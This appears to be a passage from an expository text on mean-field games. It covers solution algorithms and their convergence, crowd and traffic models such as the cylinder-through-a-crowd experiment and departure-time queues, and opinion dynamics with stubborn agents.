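In a potential game, the equilibria are the critical points of a single quantity, and an algorithm can look for them by making this quantity smaller. The conformity example is a potential game. For the contrarians above, and apart from terms that do not depend on the mean, the potential is

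2.5M² − 4M,

where M is the final mean. It is smallest at the equilibrium, M = 0.8. Plain iteration visits the means 0, 2, −1 and 3.5, where the potential is 0, 2, 6.5 and 16.6, so it climbs. For θ = 2 and T = 3, the potential is M − M²/3. The equilibrium at 1.5 is its maximum, and any method that goes downhill moves away from it.

The conditional gradient method works as follows.

1. Compute the cost of every place and time, given the current path of the population.
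2. Pretend that these costs stay the same however many people move, and find the population path that minimises total cost. This is the best response of a single agent, so it takes one backward and one forward solve.
3. Move the current path a fraction δ of the way towards this best response.

Plain iteration takes the full move (δ = 1), which can overshoot because step 2 ignores the curvature of the potential. With δ = 1/(k + 1), the method is fictitious play. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) reports that for potential games with δ = p/(k + p), where p is any positive constant, the error shrinks at least as fast as k to the power −p, and that a later proof extended this rate to games without a potential. The rate cannot hold for every game, because fictitious play diverges in the game with θ = 2.

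A computation on a grid has two errors, one from stopping after k rounds and one from the grid itself. Until 2026, proofs of explicit rates for this method covered only the first. Nakamura and Saito bound the total error for quadratic effort costs and a crowding cost that has a potential and satisfies Lasry-Lions monotonicity. They make the backward equation linear with the same substitution as in the existence proof. Their bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as k grows and a grid term. The grid term is proportional to the time step plus the square of the grid spacing if the solution is smooth enough. It also contains a factor that can grow slowly with k, typically like log k. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that more rounds on a fixed grid will keep improving the result, so the grid should become finer as the number of rounds increases.

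### Convergence without a potential

Many games have no potential, for instance when two groups respond to each other in different ways, but Lasry-Lions monotonicity can take its place. Let z be the pair (m,u) and F(z) the amount by which z fails to satisfy the two equations. Under the monotonicity condition, and with a suitable choice of signs, the direction −F(z) never leads away from a solution. An algorithm can therefore follow this direction from any starting point, although the density may become negative along the way.

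Yan, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *A Globally Convergent Flow for Time-Dependent Mean Field Games*, prevent this by multiplying the change in the density by the density. In a version for the beach, the density at each spot grows at a percentage rate equal to the average cost minus the cost at that spot. If people start evenly spread and V(x) = x, the cost rises from 1 at the water to 2 at the back, so the density initially grows at a rate of 50 per cent at the water and shrinks at the same rate at the back. The density can approach zero but never cross it, and the total stays the same.

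Earlier flows of this kind handled stationary games. The time-dependent system is harder because m must keep its initial value and u its final value throughout the flow. Yan and colleagues put the problem on a grid, hold these two sets of values fixed and let the flow change only the rest. They prove that the flow converges to the solution of the grid problem from any positive starting density.

*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) avoids solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation at all. It solves for the share of people at each place taking each action at each time, with the Fokker-Planck equation as a constraint and u as its Lagrange multiplier. Each round shifts people towards actions that look better under the current u, and adjusts u where the constraint fails.

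Updating the minimisation variables and the prices at the same time can make the algorithm circle around the solution. In the simplest problem of this kind, with one number to minimise over and one price, a step of size 0.1 ends about 0.5 per cent further from the solution than it began. To correct this, the algorithm can take a trial step, compute the update directions there, and use them to take the real step from the original point. In the same problem, each real step ends about 0.5 per cent closer to the solution.

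The proof assumes Lasry-Lions monotonicity and that the crowd affects only costs, not how people move. After K rounds, the average of the computed populations, corrected so that it satisfies the Fokker-Planck equation, is an approximate equilibrium. One agent could gain at most a constant divided by √K by deviating, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

For games without noise, Mészáros and Osborne use displacement monotonicity instead. They follow N sample agents and prove that, for any horizon, the error is at most a constant times the sum of the time step and the error in representing m₀ by N points. For agents in d dimensions, the error in representing m₀ can be as small as order N^(−1/d). Solving the sample agents' equations by plain iteration requires a short horizon, so for longer horizons they nest iterations over short stretches of time inside an iteration over the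 whole horizon.

A game that satisfies only the weaker form of Lasry-Lions monotonicity can have several equilibria. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives an algorithm with a proven convergence rate that also applies to such games.

### The algorithms on a test

Guo and Laurière ran several algorithms on a crowd in a concert room, modelled as a grid of 15 by 15 cells, including walls. The crowd starts on twenty cells and moves for twenty time steps, drawn towards two points at the bottom wall. Each person's reward falls with distance from these points, with each step they take, and with the logarithm of the density in their cell.

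The measure of success is exploitability, the most one agent could gain by switching plans while the population stays the same. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and computing it takes only one best response, so one can check an answer without knowing the true solution. For scale, one step of walking carries a penalty of about 0.067 here.

The test included plain and damped iteration, fictitious play, and softmax versions, in which agents choose every action with some probability, and lower-cost actions with exponentially higher probability. At the temperature used, 0.1, someone choosing between exits with costs of 1 and 1.1 would take the worse one 27 per cent of the time. Softmax prevents a tiny change in the forecast from sending everybody to the other exit, but the result is only an approximate equilibrium. Online mirror descent works out the cost of each action if the agent otherwise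 kept to the current plan, adds this to a running total over all rounds, and applies softmax to the totals, without computing a best response.

After 1,000 rounds the results were:

| Setting | Random moves | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concert room, mild crowding cost | no | mirror descent 0.0077 |
| Concert room, mild crowding cost | yes | mirror descent 0.00075 |
| Concert room, crowding cost ten times higher | no | softmax fictitious play 0.53, mirror descent 0.66 |
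| Concert room, crowding cost ten times higher | yes | fictitious play 0.17, softmax fictitious play 0.46, mirror descent 0.48 |
| Maze | no | mirror descent 0.045 |
| Maze | yes | mirror descent 0.000095 |

With the mild crowding cost, plain iteration and its softmax version kept oscillating at high exploitability. Damping with α = 0.01 was slow at first because 37 per cent of the initial guess remained after 100 rounds. It later oscillated when there were no random moves, and was still improving after 1,000 rounds when there were. Fictitious play did better than its softmax version in both cases. Plain iteration also did badly in the maze, which is smaller, with 7 by 7 cells, and has everybody start in the same cell.

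Mirror descent's good results depend partly on the choice of step size. A step of 0.1 was best in the maze and under the mild crowding cost, but it did very badly under the high crowding cost, where the table shows the result for a step of 0.01. Every method ran for the same number of rounds, so the test is weak evidence about which would perform best with careful tuning.

Guo and Laurière also timed two solvers on a road network with 50 cars. Twenty rounds took about 120 seconds with a standard solver for the finite game and 0.076 seconds with mirror descent on the mean-field version. The two solvers did not necessarily reach the same accuracy.

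None of these methods is designed to find several equilibria. For games with finitely many states, actions and time steps, Guo and Laurière describe a method that needs neither a potential nor monotonicity. It minimises the sum of all violations of the equilibrium conditions, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. This sum is generally not convex, so a search can get stuck, and the convergence theorem holds only for starting points close enough to an equilibrium. In a game with at least three equilibria, 65 to 75 per cent of the searches that started very near one of them ended nearest to that one. With the widest spread of starting points, the share was 25 to 45 per cent. At most 5 per cent of searches in any setting failed to find an approximate equilibrium.

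### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

The number of grid points multiplies with every dimension of the state, as the number of combinations does with every player in a finite game. If the state of an agent includes its position, speed, age and health, grids are soon out of the question. A neural network can represent u instead. It takes t and x as inputs and returns one number, and an extra dimension adds only one input. A typical solver works like this:

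1. Simulate a sample of agents who follow the plan that the network's slope implies.
2. Use the sample as an estimate of m.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its violation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and the final cost at the sampled points.
4. Repeat with the new plan.

*High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* uses a related method. Exact best responses take too much computation in high dimensions, so it replaces them with a sample of particles and trains a network to match the particles' velocities.

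Reinforcement learning does not need formulas for the costs or the law of motion. It replaces exact solutions of the equations with updates from sampled trajectories (*All in One*, 2026). In Q-learning, for example, the algorithm stores an estimate of the total future cost of each action in each state. Suppose the estimate for some action is 2.0. The agent takes the action, incurs a cost of 0.5, and arrives in a state where the lowest estimate is 1.1. The sampled total is 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves from 2.0 to 1.96. Meanwhile, the algorithm updates its estimate of the population's distribution from the states that agents visit.

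These methods lack most of the guarantees. Training a network means minimising a function with many local minima, and a small violation at the sampled points does not rule out a large one elsewhere. Yan and colleagues write that global convergence is less well understood for learning-based solvers than for other methods. Exploitability is also harder to check, because it requires computing a best response in the same high-dimensional space. If a second network fails to find a better plan, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

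Proofs exist for simpler cases. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) treats games with finitely many states and actions and no final date, and gives explicit rates for learning from a finite number of samples. It adds a bonus to each agent's objective for randomising. Agents then respond smoothly to the forecast, as with softmax, which makes the iteration a contraction under the paper's conditions. Because of the bonus, the algorithm finds the equilibrium of a slightly different game from the original.

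Some condition of this kind is hard to avoid. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for ordinary finite games, so an efficient method for all of them would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Guo and Laurière point to similar limits for mean-field games when the only condition on the costs is that they respond to the crowd at a bounded rate.

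## Crowds and traffic

Walking fits the general model with few changes. The state X is a position on the floor, the control a is a velocity, and the jolts stand for whatever the walker did not plan, such as a stumble. Walls are places with infinite cost. The running cost usually has terms for effort, time and crowd density. The time term makes people want to arrive. Modellers disagree mostly about the density term and how far ahead people look.

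### Disliking a crowd and being slowed by it

*Mean-field type modeling of nonlocal crowd aversion in pedestrian crowd dynamics* (Aurell and Djehiche, 2017) uses "crowd aversion" for the effect of density in making a place unpleasant and "congestion" for its effect in making the place harder to move through. *On a mean field game approach modeling congestion and aversion* (Lachapelle and Wolfram, 2011) treats the two as separate classes of problem in one of the first mean-field models of pedestrians.

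An aversion cost adds a term that rises with density, as in a²/2 + m/2, and this term applies whether or not people are moving. A congestion cost instead multiplies the effort term by a factor that rises with density, as in (1 + m)a²/2, so it is zero for people who stand still. *Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2017) gives a more general form, (m + c)^p |a|^q, with positive constants c and p and a power q above 1.

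Aversion makes walkers speed up where the crowd is denser, while congestion makes them slow down. Suppose that there is no noise and that the cost also includes 1/2 per unit of time until the walker reaches the exit. Crossing one metre at speed a takes time 1/a. With aversion, the cost of the metre is (1 + m)/(2a) + a/2, which is lowest at a = √(1 + m). With congestion, it is 1/(2a) + (1 + m)a/2, which is lowest at a = 1/√(1 + m).

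| Density m | Best speed with aversion | Best speed with congestion | Cost per metre in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |

If the density stayed fixed, a walker with a crowd-aversion cost and one with a congestion cost would take the same route, because each metre would add the same amount to both walkers' total costs. But the crowd-averse walker speeds up in the dense part, while the other slows down, as real pedestrians do. A congestion cost is therefore better for modelling people on their way somewhere, and an aversion cost is better for people who are standing. A model can include both.

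Lachapelle and Wolfram studied two groups, for example streams that meet in a corridor. As a simple example, suppose the corridor has a left and a right lane, and let m₁ and m₂ be the fractions of groups 1 and 2 in a person's lane. A member of group 1 incurs a penalty of m₁ + r m₂, and a member of group 2 incurs m₂ + r m₁, where r measures how much worse it is to meet the other group than one's own. If both groups split evenly, everyone's penalty is (1 + r)/2, and this is always an equilibrium. If each group has its own lane, everyone's penalty is 1, and a person who changed lanes would incur r. Separate lanes are therefore also an equilibrium when r is above 1, and there are two such equilibria because either group can take the left lane. With r = 2, the penalty is 1 in separate lanes and 1.5 in the mixed corridor.

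Lanes also form in Lachapelle and Wolfram's numerical tests. This is weak evidence that pedestrians plan, since most crowd models produce lanes (Appert-Rolland and Barbaro, 2025, *Macroscopic pedestrian dynamics modelling*).

### Walkers who see only the present

The best-known crowd model without planning is one that Roger Hughes published in 2002. It treats the crowd as a fluid whose speed v(m) falls with density. At every moment, walkers head for the exit along the route that would be fastest if the density stayed as it is now. The remaining travel time φ satisfies

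|Dφ| = 1/v(m),

which means that each metre adds 1/v(m) to the journey, and people walk in the direction in which φ falls fastest. As the density changes, the model recomputes φ.

With v(m) = 1/√(1 + m), the Hughes walker is the congestion walker of the table, who takes √(1 + m) per metre and assumes that nobody else will move. The Hughes model and a mean-field game can therefore have the same cost function and differ only in what people expect. Suppose exit A is 20 metres away, exit B is 30 metres away in the other direction, and everyone walks at 1 metre per second. A queue at A would add 15 seconds if it stayed as it is, but it will clear within 15 seconds. A Hughes walker compares 35 seconds with 30, goes to B and is out after 30 seconds. A walker who foresees that the queue will clear goes to A and is out after 20 seconds.

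Most pedestrians presumably forecast the crowd's movement only in part. Full forecasting is plausible for people who take the same route regularly, such as commuters in a station, but hard to believe of all crowds. In *A generalized mean-field game model for the dynamics of pedestrians* (2021), walkers can forecast the crowd for a limited time ahead. If that time is zero, the model makes the same assumptions as Hughes's, and if it is infinite, the model is a standard mean-field game. *From mean field games to the best reply strategy* (2019) similarly limits foresight in Lachapelle and Wolfram's model, by having walkers choose the best velocity for one short time interval at a time.

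Hughes's model is also mathematically awkward because the direction of walking changes abruptly where people are indifferent between two exits, as in the corridor with an exit at each end. Modellers can add a little noise to smooth out the change.

### Getting people out, and getting help in

Planners simulate crowds largely to find out how fast a building empties. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (2021) simulates people leaving a room under a congestion cost, once with everyone choosing for themselves and once with a coordinator who minimises the average cost. People walk more slowly where the room is full. The survey also reports the price of anarchy for a model in which the strength of congestion can vary. This is the average cost at equilibrium divided by the average cost under the coordinator. It is 1 without congestion and rises as congestion gets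 stronger, because walkers ignore how much they slow down the people around them.

A congestion cost is a soft limit, because it penalizes high density without capping it. Other models impose a hard limit, a maximum density that the crowd cannot exceed.

Aurell and Djehiche (2019), in *Modeling tagged pedestrian motion*, consider a medic who must be at a certain door at time T and chooses where to wait until then, since waiting at the door itself may carry a high risk of injury. Ordinary pedestrians in the model instead have a fixed starting point and choose where to go. Reaching the door is a strict requirement, whereas the usual final cost only penalizes ending up elsewhere. Aurell and Djehiche propose the model for positioning firefighters, medics and security staff at large events.

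### A cylinder crosses a standing crowd

Researchers who study pedestrians distinguish choosing a destination, choosing a route, and moving along it step by step. Few doubt that people plan their destination and route. Most models of the steps assume that people only react to their neighbours or, at best, avoid the next collision. *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players* (Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues, 2022) argues that people plan their steps too.

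Their evidence comes from an experiment that Alexandre Nicolas and colleagues published in 2019. Volunteers stood close together, about 2.5 per square metre, while a cylinder moved through the group in a straight line. People stepped aside and then returned to their places. The density fell in front of and behind the cylinder and rose on either side. Protesters in Hong Kong did much the same in 2019 when they parted for an ambulance.

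Bonnemain and colleagues simulated the same situation with two simpler models:

- A layer of vibrating discs, each 0.37 metres across, behaves like a granular material. The cylinder pushes the discs forward, and they pile up in front of it.
- In a collision-avoidance model, each person looks for a velocity that avoids imminent collisions, assuming that everybody else keeps moving as they are. An empty tunnel opens ahead of the cylinder, as in the experiment, but people mostly walk away from the cylinder instead of stepping aside.

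A rough calculation shows why looking further ahead matters. Suppose that walking at speed a takes an effort of a²/2 per second, and that the cylinder, moving at 0.3 metres per second, is about to touch someone who would have to step 0.4 metres sideways to clear it. Walking ahead of the cylinder for the next second takes an effort of 0.3²/2 = 0.045, while stepping aside within that second takes 0.4²/2 = 0.08. A person who considers only the next second therefore walks ahead and faces the same choice a second later. After 20 seconds, their total effort is 0.9. A person who considers all 20 seconds steps aside and later steps back, even if the sides are crowded for a while, because the total effort is only 0.16.

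Bonnemain and colleagues acknowledge that other collision-avoidance models or parameter values might do better. They conclude only that this kind of short-sighted model seems to lack an ingredient.

### From the game to a Schrödinger equation

The mean-field game that they propose is about as simple as possible. Each person minimises

E ∫ ( a²/2 + κ m(t,X) + W(t,X) ) dt,

where κ sets how much people dislike density, and W is infinite inside the cylinder and zero elsewhere. There is no final cost. (Bonnemain and colleagues also put a weight on effort, but one can divide the whole cost by this weight without changing anybody's best plan.) This is an aversion cost, as suits people who would rather stand still.

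With Δ for the Laplacian, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation outside the cylinder is

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) Δu + |Du|²/2 = κm.

The square of the slope makes this equation nonlinear. The substitution Φ = exp(−u/σ²), which also served in the proof that equilibria exist, removes it. Since u = −σ² ln Φ, the term with Δu produces a multiple of |DΦ|²/Φ² that exactly cancels the one from |Du|²/2. What remains is

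σ² ∂ₜΦ + (σ⁴/2) ΔΦ = κ m Φ.

Now let Γ = m/Φ. The Fokker-Planck equation becomes

−σ² ∂ₜΓ + (σ⁴/2) ΔΓ = κ m Γ.

The two equations differ only in the sign of the time derivative. Φ starts from the value 1 at time T and runs backward, while Γ starts from m₀/Φ at time 0 and runs forward. The density is their product, m = ΓΦ.

Physicists call an equation of this form the nonlinear Schrödinger equation. They use it to describe, among other things, Bose-Einstein condensates, which are clouds of atoms so cold that they behave like a single wave. In their version, the time derivative carries a factor i, the square root of −1, and the squared size of the wave takes the place of ΓΦ. The resemblance is useful, even though people in a crowd do not behave like quantum particles, because physicists have spent decades finding ways to solve and understand such equations.

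The equations simplify further long after the cylinder has entered the crowd and long before it leaves. The density pattern then moves with the cylinder, so it is constant in the cylinder's frame of reference and the equations no longer depend on time.

### Two ratios

In this steady state, the solution depends on the crowd only through a length and a speed:

ξ = σ²/√(2κm₀) and c_s = √(κm₀/2),

where m₀ is the density far from the cylinder. The healing length ξ is the distance over which the crowd returns to its normal density after a disturbance. The speed c_s indicates how fast people tend to move in order to even out the density. Apart from scale, the whole pattern depends on just two ratios, ξ/R and c_s/v, where R is the radius of the cylinder and v its speed.

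If c_s/v is large, moving takes people little effort, so they avoid dense spots for as long as they can and end up circulating around the cylinder. If c_s/v is small, moving fast takes a lot of effort, so they start early and put up with a crowded spot at the side for a short time. If ξ/R is small, the disturbance stays close to the cylinder.

The model matches the experiment best when both ratios are small, with ξ = 0.15 metres and c_s = 0.11 metres per second. The cylinder's radius R was about 0.37 metres, so ξ/R is about 0.4. Standing in the crowd at normal density then has the same cost per second as walking through empty space at 2c_s, or 0.22 metres per second. Since σ² = 2ξc_s, the random jolts move a person by about 0.18 metres in one second. In the rough calculation above, ten seconds at twice the normal density would add 0.24 to the cost of stepping aside, bringing it to 0.40, still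 well below the 0.9 for walking ahead.

Bonnemain and colleagues chose ξ and c_s to fit the experiment and judged the match by comparing maps of density and velocity. They say the model reproduces the main features "semi-quantitatively". Adjusting two numbers could make the model look better than it is, but the symmetry between front and back holds for every value of ξ and c_s. Reversing the cylinder's direction only exchanges Φ and Γ in the steady equations, and the density is their product. The grains and the short-sighted walkers do not show this symmetry, so it is better evidence for the model than the exact width of the gap.

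### Boarding a crowded metro

The same model can describe passengers on a platform if one changes the walls and adds a final cost that is lower aboard the train than outside when the doors close at time T. In Bonnemain and colleagues' simulation, passengers start evenly spread over the platform. Those closest to the doors rush in and squeeze together, while the others stay where they are. A photograph of a platform in Lyon at rush hour shows a similar gap between the two groups.

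No rule tells anyone to wait for the next train. To see where the gap comes from, ignore the noise and suppose that being aboard is worth 0.3, the doors close in 10 seconds, and walking a distance D in that time costs D²/20. If everyone within distance D of the doors boards, let the crowding aboard cost each of them 0.05D. The last person to board must be indifferent, so

D²/20 + 0.05D = 0.3,

which gives D = 2 metres. Someone 3 metres away would pay 0.45 in effort alone and stays behind. If nobody minded the crowding, people would board from up to 2.45 metres away. A model in which people only react to the present would need a special rule to produce this choice. The comparison with the photograph is only qualitative, though, and Bonnemain and colleagues did not fit the simulation to counts of passengers.

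### People who cannot see what is coming

The volunteers in the experiment did not always face the cylinder. In some runs they stood in random directions, and in others they turned their backs to it and had instructions not to anticipate. Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2024), in *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information*, model this lack of information by discounting future costs. A cost that lies s seconds ahead has the weight exp(−γs), so 1/γ is roughly the time for which people look ahead. They compared the model with runs at about 3.5 people per square metre and used these values:

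| Volunteers | What happened | γ | Time looked ahead | ξ | c_s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| facing the cylinder | gaps in front and behind, denser sides | 0 | no limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| random directions | shorter gap in front, denser sides | 0.5 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| backs turned, told not to anticipate | people pile up in front | 6 | 0.17 seconds | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Their analysis also explains when the pile-up occurs. With unlimited foresight, people would start to move when the cylinder is about vξ/c_s away. If they look ahead for a time 1/γ, they notice it only at a distance of v/γ. They therefore react too late if 1/γ is shorter than ξ/c_s, whatever the cylinder's speed. This threshold is 2 seconds in all three rows. The volunteers with random orientations are right at it, and those with their backs turned are far below it.

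The second row is the strongest test because only one parameter changed. In the third row, Butano and colleagues also doubled ξ and c_s, which gave the model more freedom to fit. That group also differed from the others in both orientation and instructions, and the data cannot separate their effects. The discount factor describes the second group only roughly as well, because the model gives everyone the same γ even though some members could see the cylinder and others could not.

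The original analysis of the experiment mapped density by assigning each person the area closer to them than to anyone else, which makes the density flat right up to the edge of the cylinder. In *Mean-Field Games Modeling of Anticipation in Dense Crowds*, Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2024) instead blurred each person's position into a small bell curve. This preserves the thinning at the edge, which the mean-field game also produces.

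### Contact, bodies and foresight

These models have limits that matter most where safety is at stake. In *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025) review research on crowds so tightly packed that people touch. They consider quadratic mean-field games well suited to large simulations at low or medium density. In a real crush, they argue, people can no longer choose a path, and the important factors are how forces pass between bodies, whether people can keep their balance, and when bodies lock together. They think simulating this requires three-dimensional bodies, whereas most models use points, discs or ellipses.

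Chatagnon and colleagues cite recordings of the San Fermín festival crowd in a Pamplona square, where hundreds of people spontaneously begin to sway together in large loops once density exceeds about 4 people per square metre. The cylinder experiments took place at 2.5 to 3.5 people per square metre, in an orderly group that had room to step aside. They therefore support mean-field games just below the densities where accidents become likely, but provide little evidence about crowds at those densities.

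Another limitation is that the model treats a crowd as a continuous density rather than as separate people. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro note that a fluid can flow through a gap a few centimetres wide, which is too narrow for people. Modellers can correct for this by capping the flow through a door or by averaging the density over the area around each person, as nonlocal costs do. But an average is unsuitable when the outcome depends on how a few individuals block a doorway, and Bonnemain and colleagues expect their approach to work poorly in such cases.

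Besides density, the risk of collision in a crowd depends on how people move relative to one another. Ashrafyan and Gomes (2026), in *Quantifying and Minimizing Collision Intensity in Stationary Crowd Flow*, use differences in velocity between neighbours to measure how quickly they approach one another. At the same density, streams that slide past each other have some of this risk, but a crowd that turns like a rigid disc has none. In the usual mean-field games, costs depend on the density and on one's own motion, so a walker moving the same way has the same cost in both crowds.

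Another objection is that pedestrians do not solve partial differential equations as they walk. Butano and colleagues answer that people learn such behaviour rather than compute it, much as they can tell where a ball will land without knowing the laws of motion. This answer restricts the model to familiar situations. Most people have often made room for someone in a crowd, but few have escaped from a burning theatre. The argument therefore supports the model for the cylinder but weakens it for emergencies, where planners most want predictions.

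The evidence is thin even for calm crowds. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro write that mean-field games were the first method to reproduce the cylinder experiment, but that the field needs more quantitative comparisons with data. Appert-Rolland took part in both the experiment and the modelling, so a test by an independent group, with parameters fixed in advance, would strengthen the evidence considerably.

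### Roads

Drivers compete for space as pedestrians do, but roads restrict them to fewer choices, such as when to leave, which route to take and how fast to go. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro mention mean-field models of traffic in road networks, including work by Ameli and colleagues (2022) on when people choose to leave.

A simple model of departure times, which goes back to the economist William Vickrey in 1969, works like the beach example with time in place of space. Suppose everybody wants to cross a bridge at 9:00, and the bridge needs an hour to carry them all. A minute in the queue costs 1, a minute early costs 0.5 and a minute late costs 2. At equilibrium everyone has the same cost. The first and last drivers to cross meet no queue, so their costs are equal only if the first is four times as early as the last is late. The first therefore crosses at 8:12 and the last at 9:12, each with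 a cost of 24. A driver who crosses at 9:00 has the same cost because they spend 24 minutes in the queue. If a coordinator assigned crossing times over the same hour, there would be no queue and the average cost would fall from 24 to 12, so the price of anarchy is 2.

For speed, let 1 be the top speed and m = 1 the density of a complete jam, and suppose that a driver's running cost is

a²/2 − a + am.

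The terms stand for effort, progress along the road, and the risk of driving fast among other cars. If p is the slope of the value function, the best speed is a = 1 − m − p. A driver who ignores the future has p = 0 and drives at 1 − m. This is Greenshields's relation, a long-standing rule in traffic engineering, and combining it with the conservation of cars gives the classic fluid model of traffic from the 1950s. A driver who knows of a jam ahead has a positive p, because getting closer to the jam makes the rest of the trip worse. At m = 0.2 and p = 0.3, this driver goes at 0.5 instead of 0.8, even though the road there is not full.

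Automated cars avoid the objection about foresight in principle, because engineers choose their cost function and the cars can exchange positions and compute a forecast. If other drivers are human, the model needs two groups with different costs and abilities to plan. If one operator controlled all the cars, it could program them to minimise the average cost and assign slots on the bridge, so an equilibrium would no longer be the natural goal.

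## Opinions, segregation and synchronised behaviour

Pedestrians and drivers mostly want more room, but in other situations people want to do what everybody else does, or to live near people like themselves. Costs that model conformity or a preference for similar neighbours usually violate Lasry-Lions monotonicity, so a game can have several equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on what people expect of each other.

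### When does the meeting start?

Olivier Guéant, Lasry and Lions model when a meeting will start in their lectures *Mean field games and applications* (2011). If a meeting rarely begins before most people have arrived, everyone has a reason to come late, and the late arrivals delay the start. In their model, the state is a person's distance from the meeting room and the control is walking speed. The population affects each person only through one number, the time the meeting actually starts.

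This simpler version keeps the logic. The meeting is due at 10:00 and starts once 80 per cent of the participants are there, but never before 10:00. Each person aims for some arrival time and misses it by up to ten minutes either way, with all errors equally likely. The penalty is 1 for each minute of waiting and 1 for each minute of the meeting missed. Arriving after 10:00 adds a reputational penalty of 1 per minute, whether or not the meeting has begun.

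Aiming a minute later saves a minute of waiting for those who would have arrived before the start. It costs a minute of the meeting for those who would have arrived after it, and a minute of reputation for those who would have arrived after 10:00. At the best aim these balance:

share arriving before the start = share arriving after the start + share arriving after 10:00.

If the 80 per cent rule determines the start, this equation becomes 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6, so 60 per cent of people arrive after 10:00. Arrivals are spread evenly over twenty minutes, so they run from 9:52 to 10:12. Everybody aims for 10:02, and the meeting starts at 10:08. Starting on time is not an equilibrium here, as the table shows.

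| Expected start | Time people aim for | Actual start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | 3.3 minutes before 10:00 | 2.7 minutes past |
| 2.7 minutes past | 1.6 minutes before 10:00 | 4.4 minutes past |
| 4.4 minutes past | 0.4 minutes before 10:00 | 5.6 minutes past |
| 8 minutes past | 2 minutes past | 8 minutes past |

The chair can bring the start forward to 10:02 by doubling the reputation penalty. Lowering the quorum to two thirds makes the meeting start on time, because two thirds of the participants arrive by 10:00 if they expect it to begin then. If the reputation penalty falls below 0.6 per minute, there is no equilibrium. The balance fails even when everybody arrives after 10:00, so the meeting always starts later than people expect.

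People have to plan here because they leave home before they can see who has turned up. But the numbers are invented, and the example illustrates an equilibrium but is not evidence that people reach one.

The same lectures contain a model of the Mexican wave, in which spectators around a stadium stand up and sit down in turn. Each spectator's state is a posture between 0 (seated) and 1 (standing), and the control is the speed at which it changes. The model penalises effort, postures between sitting and standing, and differences in posture between neighbours. A wave that travels round the stadium at a constant speed is an equilibrium, even with no one coordinating it. Everyone staying seated is also an equilibrium, and it carries no penalty for anyone. The model therefore explains how a wave can keep going but not why one starts.

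### Opinions and stubborn people

In an opinion game the state x is a person's opinion, say from 0 for firmly against to 1 for firmly in favour, and the control a is the speed at which it changes. A simple running cost is

a²/2 + (1 − s)(x − M)²/2 + s(x − x₀)²/2,

where M is the average opinion, x₀ the person's own initial opinion, and s, between 0 and 1, their stubbornness. The terms stand for the effort of changing one's mind, the discomfort of disagreeing with others, and the discomfort of abandoning one's first view. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) measures stubbornness in the same way, by a cost for leaving one's initial opinion. If that cost is zero for everybody, any opinion that all agents share is a Nash equilibrium.

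If everyone has the same stubbornness s, there is no noise and the game lasts a long time, people steer as in the conformity game with no final date, each towards their own compromise b = (1 − s)M + s x₀. The average stays where it started, and each person's distance from it shrinks to a fraction s of its initial value. Without stubbornness (s = 0), the population reaches a consensus. With s = 0.3, two equal camps that start at 0 and 1 move to 0.35 and 0.65 and remain two separate clusters.

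With a deadline, effort falls towards the end and agreement remains incomplete. After three units of time, 10 per cent of the original gap remains even if nobody is stubborn. *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017) similarly finds that a social network whose members pursue their own motives reaches consensus only in the long run, and that stubborn members always prevent complete consensus in a finite time.

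Laurière solves a broader family of such games, in which the crowd's average may also move people without any effort on their part. The equilibrium reduces to four ordinary differential equations. In 2013 Leonardo Stella, Fabio Bagagiolo, Dario Bauso and Giacomo Como used a mean-field game to study stubbornness and how clusters form. Bauso, Hamidou Tembine and Tamer Başar later added a disturbance that shifts opinions, and agents prepare for its worst case.

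### Averaging without planning

In most models of opinion, people do not plan ahead. In the oldest, the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. *A Game Approach to Multi-dimensional Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2023) compares this model with its main variants. Averaging on a connected network leads to consensus. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, stubborn people keep opinions diverse. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, people listen only to those with similar opinions, which leads to clusters.

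In the simplest cases, where the average stays constant, a player who plans far ahead moves towards it exactly as a person who averages does. Planning makes a difference once people expect the average to change.

Suppose that 4 per cent of the population hold opinion 1 and never change it, and that all the others start at 0, are not stubborn (s = 0) and want only to be near the average. If they simply move towards the current average, their distance from 1 shrinks at a rate equal to the stubborn share, 0.04, and halves in 17 units of time. If they plan, they realise that the average will keep rising because everyone else is following it too, so they aim well ahead of it. In equilibrium their distance from 1 then shrinks at a rate equal to the square root of the stubborn share, 0.2, and halves in 3.5 units of time.

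Both populations reach the same final opinions. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove for the DeGroot model that all opinions converge to that of a single stubborn agent. If there are stubborn people on both sides, for example 4 per cent at 1 and 2 per cent at 0, everyone else settles at 0.67 with or without planning, so the population never fully agrees. If people follow the majority instead of the average, the final state can depend on the starting one. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) shows that a large network that follows a majority rule, with stubborn agents for both opinions, can have two stable mixes of opinion.

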